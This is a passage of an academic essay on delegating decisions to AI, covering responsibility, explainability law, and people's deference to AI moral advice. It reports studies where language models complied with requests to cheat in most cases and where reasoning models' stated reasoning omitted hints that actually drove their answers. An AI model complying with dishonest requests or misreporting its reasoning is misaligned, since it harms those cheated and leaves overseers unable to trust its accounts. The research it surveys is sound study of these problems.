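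People can also hand over a decision by using a vague word. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) discuss terms on which people can reasonably differ, such as "hate speech" or "qualified". If a hiring manager asks a language model to rank the qualified applicants without saying what she means, the model has to settle on some meaning. She may never learn that there was a choice between, say, years of experience and test results. "High performer" at least appeared in the firm's own records, but here no one at the firm may have had a definition of "qualified" in mind.

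People can also delegate by asking for advice too often. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes groups of conversations in which users repeatedly asked an AI system whether they were wrong or selfish, or what they owed a relative, and accepted its verdicts without checking them. One told the system, "you're better at the moral math". Many relied on these verdicts for major decisions, such as whether to cut off contact with family members. Each question was a request for advice, and it would be difficult to say which one turned advice into delegation. The researchers selected these conversations because they were troubling, so they do not show how common the pattern is. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a review of people using AI in place of their own deliberation, calls the evidence for actual delegation uneven.

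Economists distinguish formal from real authority, which explains how people in an organisation can keep signing off on decisions that are in effect made elsewhere. *Behavioural feasible set*, by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements, applies the distinction to systems that sort incoming cases, generate options and condense long documents for managers. A board might ask for ways to save two million pounds and receive three proposals, each of which closes a branch. The directors debate them carefully and choose the best. They have formal authority over the result, but whoever or whatever left executive pay off the list had real authority over much of it. Directors have always depended on their staff in this way, and it can be sensible to leave real authority with someone better informed. The delegation is deliberate only if the directors know they are doing it, and they could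 find out by asking what the list omitted.

Park thinks that buying an AI system adds a further layer, which the paper calls stacked delegation. The firm delegates judgment to a system whose limits the vendor has already set by training it towards certain values. The firm can write better prompts, but it cannot retrain the model. Park expresses the limit as a budget, the furthest that prompts and context can move the system's behaviour from its usual pattern. Suppose that under neutral wording the system recommends option B with probability *p*, which is at least one half. To make it favour option A instead, the firm needs a budget of at least

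½ ln [1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))]

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. The firm needs about 0.51 units to reverse a recommendation that the system makes nine times in ten (*p* = 0.90), and about 1.61 to reverse one that it makes ninety-nine times in a hundred (*p* = 0.99). With a budget of 1, it could reverse only the first.

Nobody can observe the budget directly in a commercial product, so Park tested for it indirectly by giving several models 20 business decisions, each with two options, under different kinds of pressure. A version of Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation after this training than before it, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid as the trained Llama. In separate ranking tasks, the training also changed which stakeholders the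 model put first.

A firm may be better off with a rigid system if, for example, it cannot be persuaded to hide a safety defect. Human consultants also come with values their clients did not choose. But a deliberate principal needs to know which of the system's choices she cannot change. She can learn something about this before buying by giving the system the same decision in several contexts and checking whether its answer changes.

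### Why people hand over moral choices

So far the principal has been inattentive or badly informed, but she may also have a reason to prefer not to know. Economists and psychologists have tested this by letting people delegate a slightly shameful act to a machine.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 Americans according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, over ten rolls. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. The others instructed a simple program to report for them. When they had to write out what it should report for each number, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, about half chose the honest set. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy"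 and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let participants ask for cheating without describing it. Any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partly dishonest, so participants using the dial were easily classed as cheats, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method of instruction was on offer, so the dial's better cover for dishonesty did not lead more people to delegate, though they used that cover once they had it. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as people who had been given no choice, so choosing freely did not make them more careful about what they asked for.

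Later experiments let participants write instructions in ordinary language, to either a person or an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating by their own account, and in the die-roll task they did not clearly ask machines for more of it than people. In a task about declaring taxable income, participants wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than they wanted people to declare (85.0%). When asked to cheat as much as possible, however, people complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money, while the models complied in roughly 60% to 95%. Newer systems have since replaced the models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so those rates may be out of date. But when a human subordinate balks, the principal has to say what she wants again, more plainly, and she does not have to do that when a machine complies.

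In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the stranger a payment code. About 35% did, even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. People with a more prosocial disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the lower giving does not seem to be explained by less generous people choosing it. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that prosocial people feel worse about being selfish and so have more to gain from sharing the blame. Participants who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to use it. A control group had an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of sharing blame with an AI from the effect of having any intermediary.

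In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) removed personal gain from the choice. Their 5,639 participants could keep the default, a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net, switch to a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or leave the choice to a delegate and never learn the result. In the first experiment, mostly with students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In the second, with broader German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. This is surprising because earlier research had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. They may dislike it less when they would otherwise have to decide themselves.

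Hüholt and Szech believe that people persuade themselves that the AI is competent so that they can delegate with a clear conscience. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to an AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated its moral abilities higher when the money was real (2.81 rather than 2.63 on a five-point scale). Those who could delegate to a person rated AI the same either way. Because the researchers assigned these conditions at random, the stakes probably caused the difference, but it is too small to explain most of the delegation. The participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate people who had made the choice themselves, so there was little reason to think it superior.

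The three studies differ on how attractive delegation is. In the later experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, whereas Hüholt and Szech stress the appeal of AI. The tasks partly explain this difference. Reporting a die roll is tedious but easy, while the choice between charities has no obvious answer, and people who found that choice very difficult delegated more often than those who found it very easy (41.0% against 16.8%). Even in Karlsruhe, though, most people kept the decision.

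They disagree more deeply about motive. Tontrup and Sprigman describe people who use an AI to shed responsibility. When Hüholt and Szech asked participants in their first experiment for reasons, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% gave responsibility as a reason and 4% gave better judgment. Either people trust the AI more, or they find "it will decide better" a more respectable reason to give. The effect of real stakes suggests some self-deception but doesn't show how much.

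### When a deliberate delegation is an evasion

A manager might tell his hiring software to minimise the cost of absences, knowing that it will mark down women of a certain age but preferring not to say so. He has the authority to delegate the decision, understands the system, has given it a narrow scope, and can turn it off at any time. His delegation therefore passes nearly every test for being deliberate, yet he chose it to avoid answering for the result. Real companies have come close to this. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing algorithm, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that engaged in unlawful price fixing.

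A deliberate delegation can still be wrong, but it is easier to say who must answer for it. That is a good reason to insist on deliberateness, and it also gives the manager a reason to prefer vagueness. One useful test is whether he would tell applicants his standard in advance. He might have a decent reason to withhold some details, such as to stop people gaming the system. But if he would be ashamed to state his aim at all, he is using the software partly to avoid stating it.

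People can want relief from a decision without evading responsibility for it. The participants in Karlsruhe gained no money by delegating, and some of them may have felt what Danaher's physician feels when neither choice is clearly right. If she hands over the choice and remains willing to explain to both families why she did, she has not evaded responsibility, though she would come closer to doing so if she arranged never to find out who died.

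Other people may reward a decision-maker for evading responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decision-makers less if an adviser had recommended selfishness, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. But when the decision-maker had followed the advice, they held AI advisers less responsible than human ones. With an AI adviser, then, the decision-maker's punishment falls by as much, but less of the blame shifts to anyone else. The experiment tested advice, so people might react differently to outright delegation. Having less influence over an outcome may also make people more selfish. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval varied how much each participant's choices counted in training an algorithm, and people chose more selfishly when their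 choices counted for less.

None of the three sets of conditions comes with a test of whether meeting them changes what people do. The nearest is the study by Köbis and colleagues, in which participants who had to spell out their rules asked for honesty far more often than those who turned a dial. But the two methods differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A better experiment would give everyone the same system and task, and require a random half to write down the purpose, the limits and the name of the person who will answer for the result. It would then compare the two groups' decisions, including the effects on the people concerned. Measuring participants' feelings of responsibility would be a poor substitute, because someone can feel more responsible and still turn the dial to profit. The experiment would also have to run for months, so that the software's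 role had time to grow and researchers could see whether participants who had written down limits were quicker to notice the growth and reduce it.

There is better evidence that a stated limit can change what the machine does. When Köbis and colleagues reminded the models that dishonesty violates fairness, three of the four still usually cheated on request. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the principal's own message, worked best. This favours specific limits over general statements of values, although someone has to foresee the misconduct to forbid it. The results for people are less encouraging. Even participants who had to write out every false report in advance cheated more often than those who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Köbis and colleagues suggest making it the default that people do the task themselves, so that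 they at least have to decide to delegate.

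## Whether answering for a decision requires understanding it

A firm may choose its hiring software carefully, write down what the software is allowed to do, and name a manager to answer for the results. If a rejected applicant asks the manager why the software ranked him 140th, she can tell him what the software is for and why the firm bought it, but she may not know the reason for his ranking. Under the principle that accountability requires understanding, she must know enough to defend the ranking, and he must know enough to contest it.

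### Four things a person might understand

Babic and colleagues discuss a patient called Tom, whom an automated system places low in the queue for a kidney transplant. Several kinds of knowledge might help a doctor answer him. She might know how the system turns medical records into a ranking, or what led it to rank Tom 57th rather than 20th. She might know what justifies that rank, such as other patients' greater need. Or she might know the system's record, for example how often patients survived a transplant when the system predicted they would.

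Someone can understand a decision in one way but not in others. An engineer may be able to read every number in a neural network and still not know why it ranked Tom, a patient, below the next one. A doctor may have a good reason to rank Tom low, because he is unlikely to survive surgery, when the system based its ranking on something else. A hospital may know only that the system's predictions have usually been right.

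How much a person needs to know depends on what she needs the knowledge for. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the example of a Lego castle. Someone who wants to build one needs to know how the first builder did it, but someone who only wants to admire it does not. An engineer who has to repair the transplant system needs to know how it works. Tom mainly needs to know whether the hospital used the right facts about him and a fair rule.

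The reason people lack the knowledge also matters. Lazar distinguishes between secrecy, complexity and the inscrutability of models that learn from data. A court can order a company to reveal its code, but this will not help Tom if nobody, including the company, can make sense of the model.

### The case for explanation

Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) gives two reasons why people who use AI should be able to explain its decisions. The first comes from Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for an act only if they know what they are doing, which includes knowing the instrument they are using. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a risk score, without knowing how the software produced the score, is to some extent ignorant of what she is doing. The second is that the judge is responsible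 to the defendant as well as for the sentence, so he can fairly ask her why she imposed it.

The argument from Aristotle is too strong if it covers every instrument, since it would then imply that a nurse who knows no physics cannot use a thermometer responsibly. The argument about the defendant is better because it also gives a standard for how much the judge needs to know, namely enough to answer the defendant. Coeckelbergh accordingly wants a person to do the explaining, and he requires the software to be transparent enough to let her do so rather than fully transparent. People do not expect complete causal histories from one another either, but pick out what the listener wants to know, so he suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need. Where decisions come too fast for anyone to ask why, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether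 to allow so much automation.

*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (Baum and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that the judge must have an explanation of the system's recommendation available to be responsible for her decision. Taken strictly, this would give her a motive to stay ignorant. It seems more accurate to hold her responsible for relying on a score she could not explain. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) similarly argues that organisations may remain responsible for what they do not understand if they had a duty to find out.

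In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to an explanation because they need one to stand up for themselves. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex proprietary model for evaluating teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the firings. A teacher who does not know the rule cannot argue for a better one, change her teaching to meet it, or show that someone has misapplied it. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy. She thinks people need it in any institution that has power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid, including those that use no computers.

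The right she proposes would require decision-makers to state their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and tell people what usually leads to a better result, but it would not cover the model's workings. Her example of how this can help is the Australian government's "Robodebt" system, which looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It estimated their fortnightly incomes by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal jobs, who had earned little or nothing in the weeks when they claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without learning how the system had processed their own files.

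Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness is not enough for most people, even if it is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. After a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants, Vredenburgh points out, do not have this kind of help. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably does not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. Vredenburgh therefore also proposes free experts to help people, much as caseworkers help people to claim benefits.

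Robodebt is a favourable case for the right to an explanation because its rule fits into one sentence. A neural network may follow no rule that anyone can state so briefly, and a simplified account of it may be misleading. Vredenburgh would tolerate rather abstract explanations when an institution hands out benefits such as jobs, but she would forbid opaque methods that impose serious harms on people who have no chance to learn how to comply. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right, even to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

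Officials may owe the public explanations even for correct decisions. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that citizens authorise officials to use power within limits, so citizens must be able to tell whether officials stay within those limits. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of its choices. If a constable orders you to pick up litter, he cannot show that anybody appointed him. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority.

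Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules a system applied, what data it learned from, who authorised its use, and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. He does not ask for technical details. He argues that if a secret procedure rightly refuses someone a benefit, that person may have no complaint of their own, but their fellow citizens do, because someone is governing them in a way they cannot check.

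### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Babic and colleagues make the same point about paracetamol. Patients trust these drugs because trials have shown that they work and because they trust the institutions that check the trials. If an opaque system detects a disease more accurately than a simple one, a hospital that insists on the simple one will miss cases it could have caught. Some critics therefore call the preference for systems people can understand a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard try to answer this charge in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

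A doctor can answer for prescribing lithium without knowing how it works. She needs to know the drug's record and her grounds for prescribing it, so that she can say what she hoped it would do, what the trials found and what the risks were.

However, a good record covers only the use that somebody tested, as Babushkina's example of the unseen animal showed. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma at lower risk than others. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. A trial of that use might have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after some patients had died. Someone who could see how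 the model treated asthma could have noticed the problem beforehand.

Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. That gives designers a reason to build the interpretable system, since accuracy doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore the results.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker outside medicine. A defendant cannot decline a risk score the way a patient can decline a painkiller. The patient and her doctor also agree that the painkiller should stop the pain, but testing a risk score would not settle what bail decisions should achieve.

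### Whether this is a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from AI often hold it to a higher standard than they apply to humans. A judge cannot report what happened in her brain when she refused bail, and she may have thought of the reasons she gives afterwards. People still accept an account of what she believed and was trying to do. Zerilli and colleagues think people should not expect a deeper kind of account from a machine.

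This reply works well against anyone who insists on knowing a model's workings, because we don't require judges to explain how their brains work. It is less convincing when someone asks for the reasons behind a particular decision. If a judge says she refused bail because the defendant had missed two hearings, his lawyer can name another defendant who missed two hearings and whom she released. She then has to explain how the cases differ or reconsider. When software produces a reason for one decision, we can't assume the same reason will hold in the next case unless someone has tested whether the software treats similar cases alike. The same software may also influence decisions in dozens of places, as Lazar points out, so a hidden mistake can do more damage than one judge's bias.

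### Explanations after the fact

Engineers have built tools to explain decisions by models that they cannot interpret directly. One of the best known, LIME, explains a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. It builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer in that case by adding up weighted factors such as income and debt. The bank can use the weights to tell the applicant what counted against the application.

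Babic and colleagues call this a rationalisation. The original model may separate approvals from refusals along a complicated curve, which the simple model approximates with a straight line. A line can follow a curve closely at one point but not everywhere, so the bank would need different weights to explain its decision about another applicant, Stacey. Suppose a score equals the square of someone's savings, *s*². The slope of that curve is 2*s*, so an accurate tool would report a weight of 2 for Steve if he has one unit of savings, and 6 for Stacey if she has three. Both weights are right for small changes in savings, but neither shows that the score is the square of savings.

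Another tool, SHAP, uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with Alice and Bob, who share a taxi for $20. If Alice books first, her part of the trip costs $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, his part costs $15, because he has a worse customer rating, and Alice adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob. SHAP divides a model's prediction among inputs such as income and debt in the same way, but this doesn't show how the model reached the prediction.

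"Rationalisation" seems too harsh a word for a tool that correctly reports which small change would have got Steve his loan. He can use that information to plan, but it doesn't help him much in arguing that the bank's rule is unfair, since he still doesn't know the rule.

Language models can also give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not match what drove the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into test questions and looking at cases in which a model had used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the rates may be out of date. But a manager who wants to rely on a model's stated reasons should test them, for example by changing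 the supposedly decisive fact and seeing whether the answer changes.

Even an accurate explanation may lead people to blame the wrong party. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that when a system gives reasons, it looks like an agent that acted on them, so people may blame the system instead of its designers. People may also blame the person the decision is about. If a bank tells a woman that she would have got the loan with more collateral, she seems to have had control over the result, although she may have no way of getting more. The designers choose which explanations the system gives, so they could exploit both effects.

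Lima and colleagues infer this from research on how people assign blame, but do not test whether explanations have this effect. They favor models that people can understand from the start, which draw more attention to designers' choices during development. That is sensible where such a model performs well enough, but there may be none that does for images or long medical records.

### Asking for a justification instead

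Babic and colleagues conclude that people should stop looking for what led an opaque system to its decisions and ask for a justification of them instead. They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease, knowing the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

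They argue that appeal courts work in roughly this way. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not investigate whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. In Tom's case, the hospital would have to show that his place in the queue is fair given his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the claims of other patients. Suppose white patients in their fifties in poor health fill the first 50 places, and healthy black patients in their twenties, including Tom, fill the last 50. It is hard to see how the hospital could justify this order, however the model produced it.

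Babic and colleagues doubt that machines can settle conflicts between values, so they would have people write these justifications. A hospital would have to give one for a decision about scarce medical care. For many less serious decisions, people could apply for a justification, much as they can now file an appeal. Nobody would have to justify each trade made by a financial algorithm.

The proposal addresses what Tom presumably cares about most, since he could learn everything about the model and still not know whether his place was fair. But a justification can also hide an injustice. Another example from the same paper is a transparent system that allocates organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. The example is meant to show that understanding a system does not always make people trust it. If nobody understood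 the system and the owner of a red sports car asked why he was in 40th place, the hospital could point to his age and moderate need, and its answer would sound reasonable. Someone could discover the injustice only by knowing that the car counted or by comparing him with a similar patient who drove something else. The hospital therefore needs to know enough about what influenced the ranking to confirm that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined his place.

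Lazar also objects that justifying a result does not show that officials reached it properly or had the authority to decide. Babic and colleagues can accommodate part of this objection, since they allow a justification to concern the process as well as the outcome.

The hiring manager could meet this standard without learning how the model works. She would need to know what the software measures, why the firm values it, how accurate its past predictions were, and whether changing an applicant's age or postcode changes his rank. The applicant needs to know the firm's standard and which facts about him it used. Otherwise he cannot point out that the firm has the wrong exam results.

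### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a result can be certain even if the person who presents it understands very little of the argument. Zhu and colleagues recount that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from accepted rules, so a theorem whose proof passes is correct even if no human has followed the argument.

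Someone who puts her name to a machine-checked proof can answer for its correctness without understanding it. She must still understand the theorem, because the checker verifies whatever statement it is given, and she has to make sure that this is the statement her paper announces. But if she doesn't understand the proof, she cannot tell a colleague why the theorem holds, which step is new, or whether the method might solve a related problem.

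STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires every submission to come with a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

Preparing the video may help an author find mistakes in an ordinary paper, but it cannot make a theorem with a machine-checked proof any more certain. For such proofs, the requirement has to rest on something else that researchers want from one another. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this might be understanding, which helps people choose what to work on next, decide together what matters, and satisfy their curiosity, even when they no longer catch any errors. They also warn that assessors can mistake a rehearsed response for understanding, which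 is a weakness of any explanation that an author can record in advance.

Being right and understanding why are rarely so easy to separate in decisions about people. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid, but no checker can certify that Tom's place in the queue is fair. Whoever answers for his place has to understand the reasons for it, however well the system has predicted survival.

### What European law requires

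The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, as *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that assesses people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, but not to hand over a complex formula. If a company objects that the explanation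 would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

The explanation must be about what the company actually did, so a plausible story invented afterwards does not meet the requirement. Under the ruling, people can learn the reasons for a particular output, but the company does not have to show that its standard of creditworthiness is good, which is the kind of answer Babic and colleagues want for Tom.

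Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. The right covers decisions that rely on a system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice.

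Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The delay would not directly postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, but it would postpone the rule that defines a high-risk system. If the delay were adopted and a rejected job applicant invoked Article 86 in December 2026, the employer could argue that the article did not yet cover its software.

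### When someone else has the evidence

An organisation may have a clear duty to explain a decision but be unable to. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), point out that a decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources and business rules, which several companies may control. An employer may record what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but not which version of the model ran, what instructions the model received, or what threshold turned a score into a rejection. The supplier may later update the model. If an applicant rejected in spring complains in autumn, rerunning his application may give a different result and would not show what happened the first time.

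The employer can still say why it values a particular qualification, but it cannot show that the lack of it led to the rejection. It should still be held responsible because, like the public offices that Schmitz and Bryson discuss, it could have insisted on software that keeps records. Writing a better explanation afterwards cannot make up for the missing records. The fairest remedy may be for someone to reassess the application by a standard the employer can state, with the employer keeping records.

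## Whether people stay authors of decisions they share with AI

A manager who contributed only her approval to a decision can still keep complete records and explain the decision accurately to an applicant. The principle of moral authorship also requires someone to have judged the decision's ends and standards. The manager's signature on the file looks the same whether she did this or merely agreed with the software. Managers may not notice the difference themselves, because people can adopt a machine's conclusion and experience it as their own.

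### Taking a moral answer on trust

Philosophers were debating a version of this problem before people could ask chatbots for moral advice. Suppose a woman asks a friend whose judgment she trusts whether it is wrong to eat meat. The friend says it is, and the woman believes it without asking why. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls this trusting pure moral testimony. Many people think the woman should make up her own mind about whether to eat animals, though they wouldn't object if she took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

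Hills accepts that the woman may learn a moral truth in this way. But the woman lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is true, which Hills defines by six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can conclude that the act is wrong from the facts that make it wrong, and they can name those facts if they know that it is wrong. They can also do both in a similar case that nobody has explained to them. A friend can pass on a conclusion in one sentence, but people mostly acquire these abilities through practice.

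Understanding also lets people do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because someone told him to, he acts rightly, but Hills thinks his action has no moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it acts for a good reason, even though she lacks the doctor's knowledge. Hills answers that the expertise here is the doctor's, and that in the moral case it would be the adviser's.

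*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people are right to trust good moral advisers. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his richer parents to pay more than hers. They ask a friend because their own interest in the answer might bias them. An adviser may also have had more practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray. Sliwa thinks that the more troubling examples of relying on moral advice have other explanations. People disagree so much about eating meat that it is hard to know whose word to take. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is alarming because he needed to ask.

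Hills concedes that some people do better to rely on others. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She regards trusting moral testimony as less than ideal but not always wrong.

Sliwa seems right about Tom and Sara, but a recruiter has to answer to someone else. If a rejected applicant asks why two years spent caring for a parent counted against him, she cannot reply that a wise adviser said so. She will also meet applicants whose cases the adviser never discussed. Anyone who must defend decisions about other people therefore needs the abilities on Hills's list, whether or not moral worth requires them. Sliwa's defence also applies only if people have some reason to think the adviser is better placed to judge than they are.

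### What makes people follow the advice

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with British participants that tested what people respond to when an AI system gives them moral advice. The experiments used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 when it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

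In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a doctorate, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second, 490 people first asked the system about other problems. Half got sensible replies and the rest got nonsense. For example, the system told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the bad adviser at −33 and the good one at 38. But the system's later advice on the main dilemma moved both groups about equally, by an average of 18.5 points.

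In the third, 663 people used the sensible version, which always recommended the selfish option. It gave some of them good reasons, gave others only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and told the rest that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price. Participants who got only the restatement moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons were no more persuasive. Participants who got absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted.

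These participants met neither philosopher's standard. Sliwa's couple have grounds for trusting their friend, but people in the second experiment followed a system that had just given them ridiculous advice. Hills has no objection to advice when people weigh the reasons for it, but here good reasons did not make people more likely to follow it. Landes and colleagues think people ask only whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it unless something looks obviously wrong. The dilemmas may have exaggerated how little reasons matter, since everyone could see that $300 is more than $200 before the system pointed it out. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. It suggests that people find moral dilemmas a burden and will accept almost any advice that relieves them of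 it.

A laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank got a different result. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group answered in a video call with six actors. On twelve of the dilemmas, all six actors gave an answer that most people would reject. Two more groups heard the same answers from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system, but a staff member was playing recordings. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

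People who heard the reasoning conformed more than people who heard only the answers, by 0.80 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect. Their conformity did not differ significantly from that of people who faced the six actors (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations), but with only about forty people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. Landes and colleagues made the advice without reasons as long as the advice with them, whereas the voice in the Moscow experiment spoke for longer when it gave reasons. People may also have firmer views about promises to uncles than about whom to sacrifice, which would make those views harder for an argument to change.

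Long conversations could influence people more deeply than one piece of advice. *Who's in Charge?* describes conversations, some of them more than two hundred exchanges long, in which users adopted the AI system's moral vocabulary and its rules about spending, dating and careers as their own. Such a user could defend a decision fluently with reasons she had never examined, so being able to recite a reason is weak evidence of authorship. This is not peculiar to AI, since people also absorb standards from parents and colleagues without examining them.

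People's stated preferences among advisers are more encouraging. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and built three AI advisers for each of them. The first shared the person's values and recommended the option those values favoured. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite conclusion, for example telling a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would help the children. Participants most often wanted to consult the third adviser (40% of choices, about ten percentage points ahead of the second). Perhaps they wanted to test their view rather than have it confirmed, although the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, and some participants may already have preferred the other one.

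Participants were warier of advisers with a larger role. When considering new tasks, they chose no adviser 12% of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf. Those tasks were hypothetical, and people may be less careful when a real system could save them an hour.

### Feeling like the author

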